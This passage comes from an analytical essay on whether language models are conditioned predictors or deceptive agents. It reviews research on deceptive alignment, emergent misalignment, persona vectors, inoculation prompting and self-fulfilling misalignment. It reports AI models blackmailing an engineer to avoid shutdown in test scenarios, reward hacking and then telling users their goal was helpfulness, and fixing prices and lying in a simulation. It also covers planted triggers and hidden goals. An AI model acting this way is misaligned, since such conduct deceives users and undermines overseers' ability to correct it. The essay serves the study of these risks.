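An honest predictor needs extra information to avoid anthropic capture, because it has to rule out simulated sources of its data. A deceptive model doesn't need this information, because it can work out each time which interpretation of its data would bring it the most power. But it does have to specify how to measure its own goal, for instance by counting the paperclips in the world. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the likelihood of deception depends mainly on whether the honest predictor's camera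 or the deceptive model's goal has the shorter description. In the invented example, if the camera's description were 30 bits longer, the deceptive network would be favoured by a factor of about a billion.

Nobody has measured these lengths in a real network. One critic later asked why an exact description of how developers scraped the web should be simpler than an exact description of how they scored an agent's behaviour. The critic also doubted that models would learn such details before they were far more capable than people, and found the paper's secondary arguments more convincing.

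### Self-knowledge and patience

Those secondary arguments concern what a model needs besides a goal in order to deceive. It must also understand that it is a model in training. This understanding helps very little in predicting most text, so Hubinger and colleagues expected predictors to develop it later than agents trained to act in the world. They still expected predictors to develop it eventually, because a model that understands its own situation can better predict papers about machine learning, the actions of AI companies, and its own outputs where they appear in the data.

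A deceptive model also has to care about the distant future, which pre-training does not directly reward. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that this future is very distant, because pre-training covers roughly the whole internet and close oversight would probably continue through much of the later training. Deception is worthwhile only if the model values what it could achieve after escaping oversight more than everything it could achieve before. A goal that extended only slightly beyond the current prediction would give the model no reason to deceive, so there is no obvious series of small improvements that leads to a deceptive model.

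On the other hand, a model that predicts people well needs some mechanism for long-term planning, and gradient descent might repurpose that mechanism to pursue the model's own goals. Hubinger and colleagues thought this especially likely once developers add reinforcement learning.

### The case that a good predictor becomes a consequentialist

An argument posted on LessWrong in 2022 reaches the opposite conclusion without assuming that the predictor has an unrelated goal. According to this argument, predictors tend to become consequentialists about accuracy, meaning that they try to maximise it and consider every available means, including manipulating people or breaking into the computers they run on.

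A very general predictor has to manage its own thinking. Thousands of times a second, it chooses which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop and answer. Training has shaped these choices to serve accuracy. If the predictor then becomes able to seize more computing power, doing so is the natural extension of the same pattern. Training only on past data would not prevent this, because a capable enough predictor could work out how to influence the world without any practice. The author conceded that none of this is certain to follow, but considered it the right assumption without better evidence.

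A commenter replied that the argument does not explain why gradient descent would build such a system. A network that predicts well in training and afterwards crashes or shows a picture of a paperclip also fits the training data perfectly. Before a network could reliably tell whether it was in training, it would sometimes guess wrong and sacrifice accuracy to influence the world, and the next update would weaken whatever had caused the error. The author answered that a network too weak to influence anything would behave just like an honest one, and would start to deceive only when it understood its position. They disagreed, in effect, about whether a network would become able to attempt deception before it could hide it.

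Hubinger and colleagues shared part of this worry. They warned that a predictor that needs to solve a hard problem might search through possible programs and run one that has harmful goals. Unlike an aligned agent, a predictor has no reason to try to avoid this. The predictor might also come to treat the rest of the world as a resource for making predictions. They suggested having models do their hard reasoning in many small steps that people can oversee.

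Michael Cohen, the critic of Christiano's universal prior argument, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind later answered an older version of the consequentialist case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). They consider systems trained to imitate people, and suppose that part of such a system does direct its attention in pursuit of accuracy. To choose well, that part needs some model of what its choices affect. A simple model includes only the current calculation, while a more complex one adds a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit all past experience, because engineers build computers so that calculations do not affect their surroundings. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the simple model, which contains no outside world to seize.

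One reply is that a good predictor already has a detailed model of Earth, including its own computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that this model covers only what the system actually does. To plan, the system would also need to represent what would happen if it did something else, which takes extra information. However, it may need little extra information if its training data contain a great deal about computer security and AI systems like itself.

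They also doubt that a deceptive network could survive training. They argue that such a network must contain a part that predicts people, and that during training its planner would only pass along that part's output. Gradient descent should therefore replace the planner with something that does nothing, or repurpose it for useful work such as spotting exceptions. This argument is most convincing if planning and prediction occupy separate parts of the network. If the model plans with the same machinery it uses to predict people who plan, updates can't remove the planner without making the predictions worse.

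Their most general argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. That is true, but the argument depends on the system continuing to imitate people well outside its training data, which is what the two sides dispute.

### What Yudkowsky's argument shows about ability

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues against another reassuring belief, that a model trained on human text can become no more intelligent than the people who wrote it. One of its examples is a hash printed before the original text. Predicting that text from the hash is far harder than writing both down. A model predicting a scientific paper also has to foresee results that the scientists observed and then recorded. A writer may spend hours on a passage that GPT-4 has to predict token by token, with a limited number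 of computing steps for each.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is someone who makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo". A mind that had given "mongo" a 20 percent probability beforehand would have to understand the speaker extraordinarily well. It could also imitate the speaker convincingly, including the speaker's mistakes, without being prone to those mistakes itself.

These examples show that log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. One reader observed that the same is true of practically any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. But rewarding improvement does not determine how far a real model will improve. In the replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect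 play requires breaking the encryption, which is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet if a trained program wins 33 percent of its games, it is only guessing, and the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of its intelligence.

Christiano also distinguished two ways a model could be useful. It might think in order to predict what a person would write, or it might do its best thinking by predicting a person's thoughts. One way to compare them is to ask a model to forecast a news story directly, and then ask it to predict a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second forecast is better, the model is benefiting from human methods of reasoning that it has learned to copy. Christiano expected this to remain an open empirical question until long after AI transforms the world, though in the limit the model would not need the human steps.

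None of this shows that predictors have goals. A network could reverse every hash it was given without trying to bring anything about. A model of people must contain some ability to plan, but this does not imply that it has a goal either. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a routine that plans a series of emails and payments to get computers manufactured. The plan has no effect until something sends the emails, and a routine that exists to predict human planners is not connected to anything that would send them.

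Yudkowsky's argument weakens one reason for trusting a predictor, that it probably thinks as people do. He wrote that because GPTs' task differs from being a person, it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking like one. The essay ends with the stronger claim that GPTs are predictors, not simulators. One reviewer objected that the essay supports only a claim about the training task. The title of another essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes the same distinction between an AI and the task it is trained on. The consequentialist argument does concern goals, but it depends on the unproven step from managing one's own calculations to managing the world.

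### Hubinger's revised estimate

In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10 percent chance that scaling up pre-training would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1–5 percent in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He wrote that training on a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this had remained true through substantial scaling, though it could still change. He had always considered reinforcement learning more dangerous, and he remained very worried about it.

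In an online exchange before the review, Hubinger wrote that since about mid-2022 he had thought pre-training, even with light post-training, was unlikely to produce a coherent deceptive agent, and put the chance at about 1 percent. Another researcher quoted an older estimate of his, of about 30 percent, that deceptive language models would appear if GPT-style models were the first route to world-changing AI. Hubinger replied that the 30 percent also covered heavier training after pre-training. He agreed that 1 percent was too low and raised his estimate to 5 percent, citing a talk in which he had given 5–10 percent.

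Only the 5–10 percent and 1–5 percent estimates are directly comparable. The 30 percent covers much more than pre-training, and the review's figure is the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that a deceptive agent exists. Another participant in the exchange added that hardly anyone had seriously predicted that pre-training alone would produce consistent agency, so its absence is weak evidence about which theorists were right.

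How far the absence of visible agents should lower the estimate depends on how well an agent could hide. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a hidden agent was 7.5 percent, the middle of Hubinger's earlier range, and that such an agent would have given itself away by now with probability *d*. If nothing has come to light, the probability becomes

0.075(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.075*d*)

This is about 3 percent, the middle of the new range, if *d* is 0.6, but 6.8 percent, hardly any change, if *d* is 0.1. The lower estimate makes sense if a hidden agent would more likely than not have shown itself. Hubinger's talk gives some reason to think so, since he expected early deceptive models to be clumsy enough that people could catch some of them by staging a false opportunity to misbehave.

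Experience also provides less evidence about much stronger base models. The researcher who questioned Hubinger's figures put the chance of deception at perhaps 5 percent if pre-training alone, without long written reasoning, produced systems that could replace all human experts. Such systems would have to do a great deal of reasoning where nobody could read it. Developers have instead built their strongest systems using post-training and written reasoning, so this case remains untested.

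### What could reveal a hidden agent

Asking a base model about its goals is of little use. Hubinger and colleagues proposed asking models whether they want money or would resist being shut down, but only to spot early signs of agency, not to prove that deception is absent. A pure predictor will answer yes if it is predicting a character who would, and a deceptive agent can answer no.

A commenter on their work suggested that a pattern of errors would be a better sign. A hidden agent that acted on its goal would make errors that kept pushing towards the same outcome. In the earlier negotiation over a car, a model that gave a sale too high a probability might simply be badly calibrated. If it also made errors in medical, legal and political documents, and all of them favoured the same company, an agent would be a more natural explanation. This test needs documents whose real continuation people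 have, and a patient agent would predict those honestly. The test can't be applied to the counterfactual worlds that conditioning relies on, because they have no real continuation to compare with the prediction.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore put more hope in interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They wanted tools that could find the prerequisites for deception, such as long-term goals and an understanding of the training process, before a model combined them. A model that only predicts people also represents long-term goals, so a tool would have to show that a goal influences the model's output even when no character in the text has that goal. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends practising on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned in ways only interpretability can detect. Researchers then know what a tool should find, but a tool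 that finds planted goals could still miss one that arose during ordinary pre-training.

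## Whether fine-tuned assistants are still conditioned predictors

Nearly all the language models people use have had post-training. The analyses of conditioning and imitation apply to them only if post-training selects among characters the base model could already predict. If it instead builds an agent with its own goals, careful conditioning offers no protection.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

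Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may leave a predictor that behaves as if it had an invisible prompt, such as one introducing a helpful expert. Hubinger and colleagues named this first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in 2023. They thought it was plausible but uncertain, and described two ways it could be false.

Fine-tuning might start with a model that predicts what a very helpful person would write. Only the part that works out how to get good results earns reward, so gradient descent could discard the rest and let that part choose the output directly. The model would then be an agent built from parts it once used for prediction.

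The other danger is that the condition takes too much information to store. A user supplies an ordinary prompt, but the network has to store a condition that training builds in. Specifying exactly the right helpful character might take more information than specifying a deceptive agent with a simple goal, and training that favours simple networks would then favour the agent. Hubinger and colleagues suggested mixing ordinary pre-training into the later training, so that the network would still need to be able to predict writers other than the helpful character.

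Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have built in. Rewarding a model for images that contain a cat amounts to conditioning on a cat. Rewarding it for images that people find beautiful could amount to conditioning on a more beautiful world, on the raters' tastes, or on someone who wants the raters' approval.

### When a reward acts as evidence

The hypothesis has some mathematical support. If training maximises reward alone, the ideal model puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest. Developers therefore often add a penalty for departing from the base model, and maximise

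average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P_new/P_base) over the new model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model favours text that the base model thought unlikely. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the model with the best possible total is

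P_new(*x*) = P_base(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for text *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a base model continuing a forum thread writes as a helpful expert 20 percent of the time and as a heckler 80 percent. Raters give every expert reply a reward of 1 and every heckler reply 0. The odds of getting the expert start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). If β is 0.5, the odds rise to 1.85 and the expert writes 65 percent of the replies. If β is 0.1, the expert writes 99.98 percent. Training makes expert replies more common but leaves their probabilities relative to one another unchanged.

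The update is exactly conditioning for one kind of reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely a reply is to have some property, then using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If raters consider the expert's replies 90 percent likely to be helpful and the heckler's 10 percent, and β is 1, the expert's share rises from 20 percent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for someone who learns that the reply was helpful.

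Other rewards can make characters common that the base model rarely plays. Suppose a flatterer writes 1 percent of the base model's replies, taken from the heckler's share, and raters like flattery enough to give it a reward of 1.5. After fine-tuning, the flatterer writes 8 percent of the replies if β is 0.5. If β is 0.1, it writes 88 percent and the expert writes 12 percent.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps, so the result also covers agents. However, the formula alone can't show that a trained model is still a predictor, because any model that writes only things the base model could have written is the exact Bayesian update for some reward, namely β ln(P_new/P_base). A ruthless agent would satisfy the formula as well as a helpful expert. The size of the update is more informative. If β is 0.01, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by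 more than 10⁴³, so the base model's probabilities hardly matter.

Real training also falls short of the ideal. Developers often limit drift by stopping training early instead of relying on the penalty, and Hubinger and colleagues doubted that the exact result would hold in that case. RLHF models also tend to find one kind of high-scoring answer and repeat it, a problem known as mode collapse. Under the formula, a model would not lose variety among equally good answers.

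### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, extends this idea to post-training in general. It starts from the simulator view of base models, in which a chat transcript is a document where one character, the Assistant, answers a user. Before post-training, the model has only a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs an input with a response, and training gives more weight to the kinds of Assistant that would have given that response. On this view, people should predict the finished product's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do, much as they might ask about a character in a novel.

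Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant may vary between conversations and that post-training can teach the model something new. For instance, no character in the pre-training data could use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so on their account the model learns during post-training that the Assistant can use it. This flexibility makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute.

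Some of their evidence comes from odd behaviour that nobody trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned AI's goal. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably picked it up from texts about AI.

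Research on the internals of models also supports the theory. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. They computed each vector by subtracting the model's average activity when it expressed the opposite of a trait from its average when it expressed the trait. Adding the vector during generation strengthened the trait. In the open model OLMo-3, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, and vectors from base versions still steered the fully post-trained model, so post-training had kept these directions. This is good evidence that post-training reuses characters from pre-training, but it doesn't rule out that other mechanisms are also involved.

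### What insecure code implies about its author

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on how a narrow change in behaviour can spread. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small dataset in which users asked for ordinary Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. The misaligned models scored only 47.4 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

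Two control datasets help explain the result. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

The persona selection model explains this by what the code implies about its author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1 percent chance of being malicious. A malicious Assistant inserts a security hole half the time, while an honest one does so by accident 1 percent of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34 percent, and two raise it to 96 percent. But if the user asked for insecure code and both kinds of Assistant would supply it 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 1 percent no matter how many examples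 there are.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the experiment, explained in an interview with Qureshi (2026) why the model might not learn only to be bad at code. An assistant that sabotages Python programs but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very strange character, and pre-training data would contain few like it, so a generally bad character is more probable. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

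Researchers have found signs of such characters inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into components. The component that steered the model most strongly towards misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent across four open models by strengthening single components. They searched a million web documents for text related to these components and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

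Other results are harder to explain as inference about an author. The critique *Position* (2026) reports training on unusual but harmless tastes in art and similar subjects. Such tastes are weak evidence of malice, yet 54 of 918 coherent answers to the standard questions (5.9 percent) were misaligned, compared with 4 percent in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. The low rates also conflict with a literal reading of Bayes' rule, because thousands of examples should leave the model almost certain about the character. They suggest that training shifts the weights only part of the way, or that many less harmful characters would also write such code.

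Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far bad behaviour spreads. They trained five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

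where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The line explained at least 90 percent of the variation in each of 14 pairs of subjects. A steeper slope *b* means that behaviour in the new subject changes more for a given change in the trained one.

We would expect this regularity if a single underlying trait were changing. But the slope also depended on which part of the network the researchers trained. For unsafe answers in medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The training examples implied the same things about their author in both cases, so those implications can't be the only thing that determines how far a behaviour spreads.

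### Birds with old names

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4.1 on data that contained no bad behaviour. The model learned to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). It then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. Damage to the model's safety training can't explain this, but the persona account can, because people who used such names mostly lived at that time.

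The same researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Apparently, the training had taught the model which character it was playing, and the model took the rest from what it had already learned about the films.

Open models responded much less to the bird names. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened the effect by adding ordinary examples. They first trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an archaic name. Only 8.1 percent of its later answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. When they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 percent, while the rate for other users stayed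 low.

Ordinary statistical learning may account for some of what looks like inference about a character. A supporter of the persona account could say that the contrast reveals a different Assistant for Michael, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which has no characters to choose from. They labelled 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 and gave each a white patch in the corner. The classifier then mistook other patched digits for 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, the rate was 60.5 percent. When the patch always appears with the task, training tends to link the strange label to the task, and the clean examples shift that link to the patch.

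Another of their experiments is harder to explain through characters. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael, with no German words in them. They mixed these with 100,000 ordinary lists and trained a fresh copy of the model on the mixture. This new copy answered Michael's everyday questions in German 72 percent of the time, though a reader could not tell from the lists that their author spoke German. Earlier work on such transfers found that the model producing the data and the model trained on it must start from the same network, so the trait seems to pass through similarities between their parameters, regardless of what the text implies about its author.

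### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training on insecure code causes trouble because the code implies malice, developers should be able to prevent the trouble by giving an innocent reason for the code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) call this method inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they first tried it by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model reliably answered in English and often still used capitals.

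They then put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each insecure code example. When tested without that sentence after training, the models showed almost none of the usual broad misalignment but still wrote insecure code. A more specific prompt, which told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the error did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training worked better.

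Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. Tan and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation. A prompt that makes the bad answer likely also makes it less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. For example, raising the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the log loss from 4.6 to 0.7. Both explanations predict the main result.

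Dubiński and colleagues showed that the broad effect can remain hidden. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose. The models still behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the question included a note about a class, similar to the explanations in the training requests. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

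In another test, they trained models on 90 harmless personal facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the distinctive format of the 90 facts. They then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never identified as Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it.

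A theory of selection can explain why a suppressed character comes back when the prompt matches its training. But the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the Hitler character back in a substantial share of answers. If the model were inferring a character from the prompt's meaning, that instruction should have made Hitler less likely. The words it shared with the matching prompt seem to have mattered more than its meaning.

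A more direct test also went against the persona account. Marks and colleagues treat documents about the Assistant as evidence of the same kind as examples of its behaviour. They cite a model that was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when playing Pangolin. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents to teach a model that reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet the belief did not stop misalignment from spreading once the model learned to cheat, whereas a prompt with a similar message did. A model's statements about its character may therefore have little influence on how training changes that character.

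### Whether anything acts from behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency, meaning its pursuit of preferred outcomes. In one view they describe, the model is a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. In the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant. The Assistant may pursue goals, but the system has none.

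They also describe a position between the two, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model misleads its users although neither character lies, and someone studying the characters' motives would find nothing wrong.

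One of their experiments shows that a post-trained model can depart from plain prediction even when the Assistant is not speaking. They wrote a user message that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem if a coin lands heads and to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, Claude favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

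An agent distinct from the Assistant persona could have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits could have spread to everything the model writes. The model could also be writing a story in which events tend to favor the Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation is right. Under any of them, the result is a problem for anyone who wants an unbiased forecaster. Evans describes a similar bias in Qureshi's interview. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

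Other observations count against a shoggoth with strong goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues also cite a comparison in which fewer than 1 percent of a post-trained model's internal components were new. They warn that this figure may be an underestimate, because components reused from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret.

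Another criticism is that the theory treats characters as a fixed set. People also infer who they are from their past behaviour, but we wouldn't describe this as choosing from a list of personalities. A model that reflects on itself might likewise form a self-image that appears in no training document. Human ideas about identity fit a model poorly, since developers can copy it, pause it or restart a conversation from an earlier point. It could identify with its parameters, with one conversation or with a whole series of models, and each would give it different reasons to resist or accept replacement. Researchers who raise this criticism report that telling a model which identity to adopt can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

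Marks and colleagues could answer that reflection only gives the model more evidence about the Assistant. That answer would save the theory but make it less useful, because much of its practical value comes from using the pre-training data to anticipate which characters might appear.

### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent from a network that has no characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random parameters and became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing a human game. They still expect training to reuse characters in language models, because these networks can already represent agents with all sorts of goals, so there is little reason for training to build a new one. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They expect this argument for reuse to weaken as post-training grows,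 especially if developers train models for work that no human character could do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

Public information is vague about how much of this training companies do. Marks and colleagues write that post-training grew substantially in 2025, and that their theory did not seem to predict behaviour any worse by the end of the year. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that there was still little training on pursuing long-term goals in the real world. Neither source gives a share of total training, and both descriptions may now be out of date.

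Early in 2024, Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25 percent, the highest of his three estimates. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies will train models for long tasks such as running a business, because such models are valuable. These tasks reward gathering resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training produces a coherent agent with long-term goals, where a small amount would only bring out an existing character.
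3. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that training doesn't change their goals.
4. Once an agent is pretending well, rewards based on results no longer correct its goals, which could then be almost anything.

Only the second step would end the predictor account. It is plausible, but the evidence so far does not establish it. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. A coherent profit-seeking agent would do this, but so would a model playing a ruthless businessman.

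Reckless behaviour would leave the same doubt. Suppose an agent in a cybersecurity test broke into a real system because it discounted evidence that the system was real, and it did not try to hide what it had done. This would fit Hubinger's worry about rewarding results, but not his third step. An overconfident character who believed the exercise was simulated might act the same way.

Evans guesses that most of the sophisticated agency in current models still works through personas. He sees reward hacking as a possible exception, because some drive to score well may not have become part of the Assistant's character. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was reward, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

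A model could also become more dangerous while remaining a predictor of characters. Hubinger describes two kinds of misaligned AI character that a model might simulate. Those drawn from fiction tend to be crude and easy to catch. The second kind is the model's best prediction of how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave. A weak model simulates this kind badly, so reinforcement learning doesn't select it. As the model improves, that character gets better results, and training may start to select it. In 2024, Hubinger estimated a 10–15 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned characters.

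### What would show that the account has failed

The clearest sign that a fine-tuned model is no longer just a conditioned predictor would be a goal that persisted as the model changed characters. Researchers could look for one by having the model write as many different people, in documents with no Assistant, and applying the error test proposed for base models. They would need to choose outcomes that earned reward in training but that the Assistant dislikes. Otherwise, the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters would explain the result, as they might in the coin experiment.

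Another test is to have two forecasters predict the effects of a training run. One would ask what sort of character would give the rewarded responses, and the other would ask what conduct would earn the most reward. If the second did consistently better as training on long tasks increased, the persona selection model would lose its main use.

Researchers could also look for the change inside the network. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from pre-training still steered a model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The agency would no longer come from characters the base model had learned if, in models trained on much longer tasks, those directions stopped steering the models and components that first appeared in post-training controlled which plans they followed.

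## How writing about AI shapes the AI that models predict

Claude Opus 4's secret goal of making paperclips, mentioned in the previous section, is familiar from writing about AI takeover. Anthropic researchers asked the model what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model named the goal, planned how to hide it, and gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer.

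The completion shows that a model draws on existing writing about AI when it has to continue text about a scheming AI. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that there was one and the model only had to name it. A person asked to finish the sentence might have given the same answer. Marks and colleagues add that assistants at an early stage of post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips.

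A model can draw on the same material without such a leading prompt. Developers tell it that the character it is writing is an AI, so it predicts what an AI would do. It bases that prediction on what people have written about AIs, including safety research and films such as *The Terminator*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI resists in 40 percent of documents about an AI facing shutdown, while the employee turns to sabotage in 2 percent of documents about an employee facing dismissal. An accurate predictor would then make resistance by the AI 20 times as likely as sabotage by the employee, even though most of the writers meant only to warn or entertain.

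Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It differs from the self-fulfilling forecasts of petrol shortages and bank runs, where a forecaster might choose among fixed points to improve its score. Here, people wrote about dangerous AIs, developers collected the text, and the model learned a character from it, without anyone choosing a prediction for its effects. Unlike the earlier calculation about malign authors, this process doesn't require the model to predict that a malign AI exists.

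In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company's researchers, quoted in The Next Web (2026), traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when a test required the model to use software tools, it relied on what it had learned in pre-training and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

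Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs made misbehaviour much rarer, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that text about AIs can change how a model acts, but it does not show what caused the misbehaviour. Finding the cause requires comparing models that differ only in the text about AI they were trained on.

### Changing only the text about AI

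Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9 percent of the documents, including any that mentioned HAL 9000 or OpenAI and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented news articles, research papers, film plots and similar documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

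The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect extended to other situations. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

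They then gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
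|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

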